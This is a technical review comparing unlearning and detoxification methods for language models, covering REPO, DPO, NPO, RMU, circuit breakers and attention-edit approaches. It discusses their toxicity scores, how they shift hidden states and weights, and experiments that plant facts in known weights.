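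The discriminator's hidden layer makes a surprisingly large difference. With a linear discriminator, REPO's toxicity scores were about the same as NPO's, at 0.136 versus 0.139 on the forget set and 0.240 versus 0.24 on the elicitation prompts. REPO's advantage over NPO in this model therefore seems to depend on erasing information that a linear classifier misses. The neuron measurements can't show what happened to the nonlinear part of that information, because they rank neurons by a linear toxicity direction.

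Another experiment changed the discriminator's input from the hidden states of individual tokens to the average state of a short segment of tokens. On a sample prompt, standard REPO changed the hidden states mainly at toxic tokens, while this variant changed them across many tokens. Sepahvand and colleagues report that the variant also had a worse trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but they don't give scores for it.

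The chain rule explains why averaging spreads the change. If the discriminator reads the mean of n states, h̄ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n, the gradient for each state is

∂L/∂hₜ = (1/n) ∂L/∂h̄

which is the same for every token in the segment. A segment containing "you are a" and an insult would push on all four words equally. When the discriminator reads tokens one at a time, it can't do much with "you", "are" or "a", which appear in harmless text as well, so the pushes on these words largely cancel across the training data.

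The discriminator could learn to recognise steered text instead of toxic text, because the toxic continuations come from a steering method called PPLM. The harmless ones come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Sepahvand and colleagues argue that the pairs prevent REPO from learning spurious differences, because they control for topic and length. Those controls don't remove the difference in how the continuations were generated, but the drop in toxicity on the elicitation prompts suggests that REPO learned at least something about toxicity.

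### RMU and circuit breakers

Two other methods in the comparison also train on hidden states. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the states of forget-set text towards a random vector. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as L_F + α L_R, with

L_F = E[ Σₜ ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² ] over the forget set

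L_R = E[ Σₜ ‖h_new(t) − h_ref(t)‖² ] over the retain set

where u is a random vector of length 1 and c sets how far the states should move. Circuit breakers aim to cut the internal pathways that lead to harmful output.

RMU moves the unwanted states towards a random vector, while REPO moves them towards the states of harmless text, where the model can continue fluently. A random vector doesn't correspond to any normal text, so the model may be unable to continue sensibly from there. In GPT-2 small, RMU raised perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.2 to about 2,080, and the model's answers to toxic prompts were mostly unintelligible.

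Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond forgetting* that the choice of where to move hidden states matters in larger models too. They made Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states on such text. With a random vector, accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, about the level of guessing. A vector associated with truthful answers reduced it almost as much, to 28.2 per cent. It also raised accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent, whereas the random vector hardly changed this score.

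RMU is a weak baseline for toxicity because its designers built it to remove hazardous knowledge. Atil and colleagues found that it reduced toxicity only slightly in four models with seven to eight billion parameters. Their alternative trains a toxicity probe at each of nine layers, then penalises the squared dot product between the model's hidden state and each probe's direction. This reduced toxicity more, by 6 to 24 per cent. Unlike these fixed probes, REPO's discriminator keeps learning, so it can detect signs of toxicity that training has moved elsewhere.

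The evidence on circuit breakers is harder to interpret. In GPT-2 medium, they scored 0.120 on the paired data, close to REPO's 0.116, but did much worse than REPO on the elicitation prompts. Sepahvand and colleagues say that in another experiment, circuit breakers reduced toxicity on the paired data from 0.4995 in the original model to 0.2814. But the original GPT-2 small scored 0.282 on that data. If the figures refer to this model, circuit breakers had almost no effect on the paired data, and 0.4995 is their score on the elicitation prompts, where the original model scored 0.512.

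### Weights, activations and drift

The MLP key and value vectors of the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity kept cosine similarities very close to 1 with the originals under all three methods. REPO lowered the cosines slightly more than DPO and NPO did. Sepahvand and colleagues call this difference very subtle, but the relative differences can be large even when all the cosines are close to 1.

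The methods differed much more in how they changed activations. With REPO, the mean absolute change in activation rose sharply among the neurons most aligned with toxicity, where it was substantially larger than with DPO or NPO.

Plotted against alignment, the changes form a U for all three methods, with the largest changes in neurons strongly aligned or anti-aligned with toxicity and the smallest in neurons with little alignment. A simple calculation suggests why. An MLP outputs Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, so if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to one activation is

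∂L/∂mᵢ = g · vᵢ

If lowering the loss requires moving the stream away from the toxicity direction, g points roughly along that direction. The dot product is then large and positive for aligned neurons, large and negative for anti-aligned neurons, and close to zero for the rest. Training would lower the activations of aligned neurons and raise those of anti-aligned ones, both of which make the text less toxic.

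This would explain why DPO and NPO also produce a U-shaped curve. However, the measure ignores sign, so the plots don't show whether activations moved in these directions. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between alignment and signed change after DPO. This doesn't fit the calculation, unless changes in the incoming stream outweighed the effect or the effect is limited to the few neurons at the extremes.

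The U could also partly reflect which layers the neurons are in. The toxicity direction comes from a probe on the residual stream, so it can depend on the layer probed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Atil and colleagues found that probes from most pairs of layers had cosine similarities below 0.5, though probes from late layers were more similar to each other. If a late-layer direction mostly picks out late neurons, and late layers change most, aligned neurons will change more than randomly chosen ones even if training doesn't target them. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the aligned ones would remove this effect.

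Heatmaps for a sample toxic text in GPT-2 small show how far hidden states drifted at each layer and token. Under REPO, the drift was concentrated in the later layers and occurred almost entirely on the toxic tokens. DPO and NPO caused weaker drift across more layers and tokens. RMU and circuit breakers also changed mainly the later layers, but RMU's changes were scattered over many tokens, and circuit breakers seemed to affect whole layers. A similar pair of heatmaps compares the ten neurons most aligned with toxicity to ten others. Under REPO, the largest changes were in the toxicity-aligned neurons on toxic tokens.

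Each heatmap shows a single prompt, so we don't know how typical it is. Still, the contrast between REPO and RMU is what we would expect from their losses. RMU pushes every token of a forget-set text towards the same vector, whether or not that token is toxic, while REPO pushes only where the discriminator can detect a difference, and only at the final block. The location of REPO's drift is therefore good evidence that training had the effect the loss was designed to produce, but much weaker evidence about the role of toxic neurons.

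Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's deeper edits to its loss acting on the final block. But the gradient in DPO and NPO also passes through the final block, since the model computes output probabilities directly from that block's hidden state. The methods differ in which tokens' states they push, and in which direction. To make a toxic word less likely, DPO has to change the state at the token before it, from which the model predicts that word. REPO changes the state at the toxic word itself, which affects what comes next. This may be why DPO's drift looks more spread out on a heatmap organised around toxic tokens.

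The appendix text refers to the method in the key, value and activation plots as SURE, but the caption refers to it as REPO. Elsewhere in the paper, SURE is the weaker baseline from the ablations. The appendix uses "our method" and "SURE" interchangeably, so the name is probably left over from an earlier draft. The main text also attributes the larger activation changes to REPO, so the mix-up probably doesn't affect the result.

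### Better aimed, or just larger?

REPO changed the weights of whole transformer blocks substantially more than DPO and NPO did, especially from the middle of the model onwards. Sepahvand and colleagues report this result, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that detoxification comes "primarily through targeted changes in the internal activations, rather than large weight updates". That conclusion relies on the key and value vectors of 2,000 neurons, which contain less than 4 per cent of the transformer block weights in GPT-2 small. The larger edits could be in the attention matrices or in the other 35,000 or so MLP neurons.

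Those larger edits could also have caused the change in the toxic neurons' activations, by changing the input that reaches them. Edits to the neurons' own value vectors can't have done so directly, because a neuron's value vector doesn't affect its own activation. Edits to their keys could have, but the measurements don't separate the effect of the keys from that of the input.

The methods also used very different learning rates, which set the size of each training step:

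| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Circuit breakers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

REPO used a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO or NPO, with the same number of passes through the data and the same batch size. With an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam or RMSprop, a higher learning rate alone should move the weights further. DPO and NPO also capped the size of their gradients, while REPO did not.

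Sepahvand and colleagues defend the comparison by saying they used standard settings for DPO and NPO and checked that their versions matched published performance. That is a reasonable way to compare toxicity scores, but it doesn't equalise how much each method changes the model. We expect a method that moves the weights further to change activations more, even if it isn't better at finding toxic neurons.

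A high learning rate can't explain all of REPO's results, though. RMU used the same rate as REPO in GPT-2 medium and Gemma and a higher one in GPT-2 small, yet it reduced toxicity less than REPO in all three models. In GPT-2 small, RMU's drift was also scattered across tokens. REPO's focus on toxic tokens therefore probably comes from its loss, but the size of its effect on toxic neurons may depend a good deal on the learning rate.

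Comparing ratios instead of amounts would help to distinguish a larger effect from a more selective one. Suppose DPO changes the activations of toxic neurons by 0.02 on average and those of random neurons by 0.01, while REPO changes them by 0.06 and 0.03. REPO's effect on toxic neurons is three times as large, but it is no more selective, because both methods change toxic neurons twice as much as random ones. REPO would be more selective if its figures were 0.06 and 0.01. The published curves include random neurons, so Sepahvand and colleagues could calculate this ratio from their existing data.

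A fairer experiment could follow the design of *RepSelect*, in which Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared their own unlearning method with five others, including NPO and RMU but not REPO. Each method had 30 trials to find good settings, and training stopped once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text reached a KL divergence of 0.01 from the original model's. They also measured the share of each weight update that fell along the directions in which activations on the forget set vary most. It was 33 to 41 per cent for the baselines they analysed and about 6 per cent for their own method. This share doesn't automatically rise when the whole update gets larger, as a total distance would.

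The same approach would train REPO, DPO and NPO at several learning rates and compare versions with equal toxicity or equal loss of performance on ordinary text. If REPO still changed toxic neurons more, the difference would have to come from its loss function. Researchers would still need to measure the sign of the change to show suppression, and copy the activations into the original model to show that they matter. Sepahvand and colleagues did not copy activations in this way, and the DPO experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the most aligned neurons may account for only a small part of the effect.

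A model's activations can also change a lot without the model losing the information. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO bypasses GPT-2's toxic capabilities instead of removing them, and REPO aims to do better by erasing what distinguishes toxic text. But a discriminator with 16 hidden units can miss differences that a larger classifier would detect, just as the linear discriminator evidently missed something that the two-layer one detected. The obvious check is to freeze the finished model and train a new, larger classifier on its hidden states, at earlier layers as well as the last. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report this check, and rely instead on attacks that try to bring the toxic text back.

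## Can edits to the attention key and value matrices suppress a target?

Editing only the attention key or value matrices (W^K or W^V), which are distinct from the MLP key and value vectors, can suppress a target. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget invented authors from TOFU. Training only W^K cut the model's accuracy on questions about those authors by 90 per cent, and training only W^V cut it by 98 per cent. It is less clear whether attention edits work better than DPO or NPO, because few studies compare the methods on equal terms.

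### How a key edit differs from a value edit

Suppose an attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of two earlier tokens, "florist" and "mother", and gives them scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. The value vectors are (1, 0) for "florist" and (0, 1) for "mother", where the first number is the component along the target direction.

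| | Weight on "florist" | Weight on "mother" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.88 | 0.12 | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Key edit that lowers the first score by 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Value edit that shrinks the first value by 17% | 0.88 | 0.12 | (0.73, 0.12) |

Both edits lower the output along the target direction from 0.88 to 0.73. The key edit also moves attention to "mother", so the head copies more than twice as much from that token. The value edit does not change attention, and the head copies less overall.

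Changing the key by Δk changes the score by q·Δk/√d_k, where q is the query. Key edits are therefore more selective in principle, because they can affect one question without affecting another whose query is perpendicular to Δk. A smaller value affects every later token that attends to "florist" through that head. Value edits are better suited to complete removal, because a value of zero contributes nothing, whereas softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If training pushed both keys to zero, both scores would be zero, and the head would still give "florist" half of its attention.

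In practice, methods edit W^K and W^V, which all tokens share. A token with stream vector x has the value xW^V, so an edit aimed at "florist" also changes the values of other tokens with similar stream vectors.

### An early test

A question about an author doesn't usually contain the answer, so the model has to recall the answer before attention can copy it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall a fact at the tokens that name its subject, and that attention in later layers reads it from there. To test this, they used two methods to teach GPT-2 false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME rewrote MLP weights, while AttnEdit fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, changing no weight by more than 0.001.

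Both edited models completed the original prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the AttnEdit model described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME model described it as the symbol of Rome. The attention edit changed the answer to one wording of the prompt but not what the model associated with the tower. This is only weak evidence about unlearning, because adding a fact is a different task from suppressing one and the cap kept the edit small.

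### Training only the keys or only the values

Tan and colleagues' method, attention shifting, first marks the words that carry facts in the forget set, such as names, nouns and verbs. It then builds a target attention pattern for each head by cutting the weights on these words by 99 per cent and rescaling all the weights to sum to one. In the example above, this would reduce the weight on "florist" from 0.88 to 0.07. One training loss moves the model's attention towards this pattern, and a second strengthens attention to important words in the retain set.

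Tan and colleagues placed small trainable adapters on different projections to see which matrices mattered. An adapter on a projection has much the same effect as changing the projection's matrix.

| Projection with an adapter | Change in accuracy, forget set | Change in accuracy, retained knowledge | Extra passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | −98.8% | −1.6% | 0 |
| Query | −87.6% | −0.9% | 2 |
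| Key | −89.7% | −1.2% | 3 |
| Value | −97.9% | −1.8% | 2 |
| Output | −58.2% | −20.4% | 13 |

An adapter on the values can't change the attention weights in its own layer, because those depend only on queries and keys. It can reduce the attention loss only by changing the residual stream that later layers receive. So the result shows that changing W^V is enough to suppress the answers, but it doesn't show that the values of the words carrying the fact shrank. Adapters on the output matrix W^O can also affect this loss only through later layers, and it is unclear why they did so much worse.

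Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, shrink the values directly. Their October 2026 paper concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. SIEVE puts LoRA adapters on the value projections in every layer of the language decoder and freezes everything else, so it is an edit to W^V alone. It uses two losses, one for each set of examples:

L_forget = −L_CE + mean over layers of ‖V‖²

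L_retain = L_CE + mean over layers of ‖V − V_ref‖²

L_CE is the ordinary prediction loss, V holds the value vectors for an example, and V_ref holds the reference model's. On forget examples, training makes the text less likely and pushes the value vectors towards zero. On retain examples, it keeps the text likely and the value vectors close to V_ref.

The test data come from MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 invented people with photographs and biographies. The forget and retain sets can include the same person, so the model may have to forget someone's occupation but remember their hobby, for example. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage accuracy on questions with images. The last column uses reworded questions about the facts to be forgotten, with altered photographs.

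| | Forget set, multiple choice | Retain set, multiple choice | Retain set, fill in the blank | Reworded questions, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 50.2 |
| Key suppression | 21.1 | 34.3 | 5.5 | 49.3 |
| SIEVE (value suppression) | 20.1 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 44.4 |
| SIEVE without the term that shrinks values | 57.4 | 40.3 | 17.7 | 40.3 |
| SIEVE without the term that makes forget text less likely | 64.4 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 46.2 |

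Suppressing keys and suppressing values caused about the same amount of forgetting on the multiple-choice questions, but suppressing values preserved much more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Key edits can potentially be selective, but this didn't help here, perhaps because pushing keys to zero spreads a head's attention across irrelevant tokens.

Shrinking the values without also making the forget text less likely reduced accuracy only from 69.7 to 64.4 per cent, possibly because the forgotten and retained facts share photographs. If the image comes before the question, the values at its tokens are the same whether the question is about a forgotten occupation or a retained hobby. One loss pulls these values towards zero and the other pulls them towards V_ref. With equal weight on both, the sum ‖V‖² + ‖V − V_ref‖² is smallest when V is half of V_ref, so the photograph's values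 would shrink but not reach zero.

The suppression was also much weaker on reworded questions with altered photographs, where accuracy fell by only 6 points, compared with 50 on the original forget questions. The version without value suppression did better on the altered questions. Like AttnEdit, SIEVE seems to have depended partly on the form of the prompt.

Goh and colleagues compared attention maps in LLaVA's last two layers and saw only minor changes. This is partly because SIEVE doesn't train W^Q or W^K, but changes in the residual stream could still have altered the queries and keys in these layers.

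These results could carry over to text-only models, because SIEVE edits an ordinary language decoder. Goh and colleagues also asked questions without images, although every training example included an image. LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 48.3 to 24.2 per cent, and on reworded questions from 43.4 to 25.5 per cent. Its free-text answers to retained questions also got worse, with a measure of overlap with the correct answer falling from 0.625 to 0.418. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy on forgotten facts fell from 53.6 to 39.0 per cent.

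The advantage of values over keys is less likely to carry over, because Goh and colleagues tested it in one model and only with images. Tan and colleagues' text-only results are a better guide. In those results, editing the values caused more forgetting than editing the keys, with a similar loss of the knowledge meant to be retained.

### Cutting the path to sensitive tokens

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, target particular routes through attention. Their method, attention decoupling unlearning (ADU), measures how far back each head attends on average. The 30 per cent of heads with the longest reach count as global, and the 30 per cent with the shortest count as local. ADU then looks for tokens where the local heads' average distance changes suddenly, such as an "in" before a place name. It pairs these with earlier sensitive tokens that global heads keep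 attending to. Each pair, together with a global head, forms a path, and the forget loss is the average attention weight over all N paths:

L_forget = (1/N) Σ A_path

Two other terms preserve the model's predictions on the retain set and the attention of local heads. ADU trains LoRA adapters on W^Q, W^K, W^V and W^O in the layers with global heads, so it changes both the key and value matrices, but its forget loss acts only on attention weights. Lowering a token's attention weight doesn't guarantee that the head copies less from it, because the token's value can grow. If the weight halves and the value doubles, the head copies as much as before. ADU's theoretical guarantee assumes a limit on the size of the values.

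The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.9 to 27.3 per cent on biology and from 45.4 to 28.0 per cent on cybersecurity, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU fell from 68.2 to 62.8 per cent.

Chen, Ye and colleagues then tested whether the chosen paths caused the effect. A path's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the value it carries. Restoring the chosen paths' original contributions in the unlearned model raised average WMDP accuracy from 27.7 to 47.2 per cent, undoing 63 per cent of the reduction. Restoring an equal number of random paths raised it only to 28.8 per cent. However, ADU selects tokens that attract persistent attention, so the random paths probably contributed much less originally.

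Because each contribution combines an attention weight and a value vector, this test can't separate the effect of the keys from that of the values. Later layers could also respond to the restored contributions, so much of the recovery may have come through MLP activations, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

Without the path loss, ADU still reduced average accuracy from 58.6 to 47.8 per cent, about a third of the reduction from full ADU. The remaining losses did not penalise hazardous knowledge, so part of ADU's reduction may be a side effect of fine-tuning.

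Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, use attention only to create a training target. They copy the model and divide all the copy's attention scores by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the same as the key edit in the two-token example. This flatter attention makes the copy much worse at predicting factual words, but affects its predictions of grammatical words such as "is" and "the" less.

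The original model is then trained to match the copy's output probabilities on the forget set. The loss doesn't act on the trained model's own attention, so the method shows that precise attention matters for recalling facts, but it doesn't show which weights change when the model forgets them.

### Selecting attention heads

ALMPU, the method in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026), works with the outputs of attention heads. It first freezes the model and learns a set of scaling factors for each head that improve the model's predictions of hazardous biology text. It treats the heads with the largest factors as the most sensitive. It then alternates between training the model's weights with the RMU loss and learning small additions to the sensitive heads' outputs that push the model back towards its original predictions.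 If the weights learn to suppress the knowledge despite this opposition, the suppression should be harder to undo with later fine-tuning.

In Zephyr 7B, the choice of heads made almost no difference to the initial suppression. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.6 to 29.9 per cent with the selected heads, and to 30.8 per cent with a random quarter of the heads in one layer. The choice mattered more after Tian and Zhou fine-tuned the model on 25 examples from the forget set, which raised accuracy to 46.6 per cent with the selected heads and 54.9 per cent with the random ones. Using all the heads gave weaker suppression at first, but accuracy after fine-tuning was 45.2 per cent.

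ALMPU is weak evidence on whether editing the key and value matrices can suppress a target, because the suppression comes from the RMU loss, which acts on a layer's hidden states. The selected heads mainly affect how well that suppression persists.

### Heads that still carry the old answer

Attention heads can still supply a target after an edit suppresses it in another part of the model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied edited models that appear to have learned a new fact but return to the old one for some prompts. For example, an edited model may complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump, but answer Joe Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

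Xie and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B after edits by ROME, which changes only MLP weights. They applied the model's output matrix to each attention head's output and found several heads in late layers that favoured the old answer. Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57 to 36 per cent and raised that of the new answer from 16 to 21 per cent. These heads therefore explain only part of the reversal.

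All the prompts in this experiment contained the old answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt instead of retrieving stored knowledge. A smaller experiment on unlearning largely avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B forget chosen targets, then searched for text strings that made it answer again. They found 50 such cases, and late attention heads were again active.

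They then split the heads' output matrices into directions with singular value decomposition. Removing the 5 per cent of directions that contributed most to the old answer cut its probability from 54 to 35 per cent, and removing the top 10 per cent cut it to 29 per cent. Some drop was likely because they had chosen the directions for their contribution to that answer, but the experiment still shows that the model could retrieve the knowledge through attention after gradient ascent.

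Attention edits could still work, and Xie and colleagues suggest changing the later attention layers as a possible remedy. But their results suggest that editing only a few heads could miss others that carry the same answer.

### Comparisons with DPO and NPO

| Method | Weights that change | What the forget loss acts on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting | Query and key, in the main version | Attention weights | NPO |
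| SIEVE | Value | Value vectors and output probabilities | NPO |
| ADU | Query, key, value and output | Attention weights on chosen paths | NPO |
| Attention smoothing | Not limited to attention | Output probabilities | DPO and NPO |
| ALMPU | Trained with the RMU loss, not aimed at keys or values | Hidden states | DPO and NPO |

Tan and colleagues come closest to a fair test of attention shifting against NPO. For both methods, they trained only adapters, used the same amount of retained data, and continued until accuracy on the forget set was 0.2 or lower. Accuracy on the remaining authors was 0.72 with attention shifting and 0.41 with NPO after the model had forgotten one author, 0.71 and 0.55 after five, and 0.72 and 0.38 after ten.

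NPO did better than attention shifting on forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model. In the five-author experiment, NPO with an ordinary retain loss scored 0.53 and attention shifting scored 0.17. Tan and colleagues argue that this measure penalises a model for refusing to answer, which they consider the safer behaviour. NPO's settings may also have been poor, since Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain loss preserved most of the model's usefulness on TOFU.

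Zare Zade and colleagues compared attention smoothing with DPO and NPO on the same Llama 2 chat model, using the same retain losses. With 20 authors to forget and a KL retain loss, the scores out of 100 were:

| | Model utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| NPO | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer | 0.0 | 74.4 |

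Utility is a harmonic mean of several measures, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. DPO's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model lost every ability.

In Tian and Zhou's comparison, three methods first suppressed the target almost equally, with accuracy on hazardous questions at 29.9 per cent for ALMPU, 30.0 for NPO and 28.5 for DPO. After fine-tuning on ten examples from the forget set, accuracy rose to 33.3, 53.0 and 54.5 per cent respectively. The paper doesn't report how much each method damaged the model's general abilities. When the fine-tuning used ordinary Wikipedia text instead, ALMPU did no better than plain RMU, so its advantage over NPO in that test probably comes from the RMU loss.

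On image questions, LLaVA's accuracy on the forget set was 20.1 per cent after SIEVE and 55.7 per cent after NPO. But Goh and colleagues describe an unusual version of NPO, whose reference model was trained only on the retain set, and their formula has no retain loss. Without images, the gap in Qwen2-VL almost disappeared, at 39.0 per cent for SIEVE and 40.6 per cent for NPO.

ADU beat NPO on both forgetting and general knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. NPO left accuracy on hazardous biology at 56.4 per cent and reduced the MMLU score to 52.4 per cent. Poor settings for NPO could explain a gap on both measures, but a different balance between forgetting and usefulness can't.

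None of these experiments includes REPO or tests toxicity, which Tan and colleagues list as future work. A direct comparison would train on the toxicity pairs with one loss, such as DPO, and update only W^K, only W^V or only the MLP weights in each run.

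## Does it matter which weights are edited?

The choice of weights seems to affect the balance between forgetting and general ability less than one might expect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted facts in a known tenth of a model's MLP value vectors, and editing those vectors to remove the facts worked no better than editing a different, random tenth. The choice may matter more for whether someone can recover the forgotten material afterwards, but the main experiment on this point changed the loss as well as the choice of weights.

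### The case for localisation

If a model stored a fact in a small, separate set of weights, editing only those weights should remove the fact without affecting the model's other knowledge. Unrestricted training can damage that other knowledge, because a step that makes one answer less likely also changes weights that other answers depend on.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, turn this idea into a score for each individual weight. The score estimates how much the forget loss ℓ_f would change if one weight θᵢ grew or shrank slightly while the model readjusted to keep the retain loss ℓ_r low. An exact answer would need all the second derivatives of the retain loss, so they replace these with a single constant γ:

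Sᵢ = θᵢ · ∂ℓ_f/∂θᵢ − (1/γ) · ∂ℓ_r/∂θᵢ · ∂ℓ_f/∂θᵢ

The first term is the direct effect of rescaling the weight, and the second corrects for the readjustment. WAGLE ranks weights by the magnitude of Sᵢ, trains the highest-ranked ones with an ordinary unlearning loss and freezes the others.

The constant γ largely determines what the score measures. For a weight of 0.02 with a forget gradient of 0.5 and a retain gradient of 0.001, the first term is 0.01. The second term is 500 at γ = 10⁻⁶, the setting for TOFU, and practically zero at γ = 10⁶, the setting for toxicity. On TOFU, then, WAGLE mostly selects weights that strongly affect both losses, rather than weights that matter only to the forget set. The selection is also broad. Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained 80 per cent of the weights when they reproduced the original procedure.

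The table shows Jia and colleagues' results with the NPO loss. The TOFU columns give averages of several measures for Llama 2 7B chat, and higher averages are better. The other two columns give percentage accuracy for Zephyr 7B.

| Weights trained | Forgetting, TOFU | Usefulness, TOFU | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 | 0.904 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| All | 0.958 | 0.562 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
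| Random selection | 0.955 | 0.423 | | |
| LoRA adapters | 0.940 | 0.680 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| WAGLE's selection | 0.960 | 0.619 | 30.2 | 50.3 |

WAGLE's most impressive result is its MMLU score on the hazardous-knowledge test, where it forgot slightly more than full training and kept 13 points more general knowledge. But that test did not include random weight selection as a control, so the benefit could come from freezing some of the weights, regardless of which ones. TOFU included this control, and with NPO, WAGLE clearly beat random selection on usefulness. With gradient difference instead of NPO, however, usefulness was almost the same for WAGLE (0.813) and random selection (0.809), although WAGLE forgot somewhat more.

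Jia and colleagues also tested toxicity, training Llama 2 7B to refuse. The average toxicity score on a standard set of prompts fell from 0.071 to 0.066 when they trained all the weights, and to 0.054 when they trained only the weights WAGLE selected. This comparison also lacks a random selection of weights.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) chose whole components to train by their role in recalling a fact. Other methods rank components by their effect on the output. If MLP layers recall a fact and later layers only read it out, as Meng and colleagues proposed, such a ranking can select components that merely pass the fact along. In tests on facts about athletes and on CounterFact, a common set of factual statements, training the components that recall the fact made models forget more consistently across question formats and relearn the facts less easily, with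 fewer side effects.

### Facts planted in a known place

When localised unlearning works poorly, the method may have picked the wrong weights, or editing the right ones may not help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations.

The experiments started with three existing selection methods, tested on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each method selected a tenth of the MLP value vectors, which were then trained with NPO to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. One method ranks neurons by their activations, and another, MemFlex, uses gradients. The third is WAGLE, with its scores averaged over each value vector.

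To compare methods, Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete after seeing the start. If the model needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer, the strength is 0.75. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions and plotted forgetting against retention for each blend. A larger area under the curve means a better trade-off. Using the area avoids comparing a cautious method with an aggressive one at a single arbitrary point.

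Random selection had the largest area in both models. In Llama, its area was 0.529, compared with 0.525 for WAGLE, 0.522 for the activation method and 0.491 for MemFlex. WAGLE's area was also within 0.005 of random selection's when Lee, Hwang and colleagues halved the number of vectors, switched to the RMU loss or selected individual weights as in the original procedure.

The training settings suggest a possible reason. Random vectors needed a learning rate of 0.00006 to reach nearly complete forgetting in Llama, while WAGLE's vectors needed only 0.00001. WAGLE may well find vectors with unusual influence over the forget set, but those vectors could have just as much influence over everything else.

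For the main experiment, Lee, Hwang and colleagues controlled where the knowledge was:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU retain set, updating all its weights. This model is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They picked a random tenth of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same vectors or a random tenth of the value vectors chosen from the remainder.

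The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five runs. For DPO, the preferred answer was a version of "I don't know".

| Loss | Llama, random vectors | Llama, planted vectors | OLMo, random vectors | OLMo, planted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |

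Knowing exactly where the facts were stored gave no reliable advantage. All p-values were at least 0.31, and a smaller test with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave a similar result.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also compared forget quality at the point where usefulness had dropped to 95 per cent of its starting value, but this evidence is weaker. With NPO in Llama, the scores were −9.45 for random vectors and −8.56 for planted ones. Forget quality is a p-value, so these negative scores must be logarithms. The usual threshold of 0.05 would be about −1.3 in base ten, so neither version came close to meaningful forgetting. The scores also varied a lot between runs, and five runs could easily miss a real difference.

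### How other neurons can undo the planting

Suppose that planting the facts changed the value vectors in a set T by Δvᵢ. At each token, the MLP's output then shifts by the sum of mᵢΔvᵢ over T. A different set of neurons, R, can cancel this shift if

Σ_R mⱼΔvⱼ = −Σ_T mᵢΔvᵢ

at every token of interest. For each coordinate of the output, this is a system of linear equations with one unknown per neuron in R and one equation per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so a random tenth supplies about 1,400 unknowns. If the neurons' activations differ enough between tokens, they can cancel the shift exactly on about 1,400 tokens, and approximately on more.

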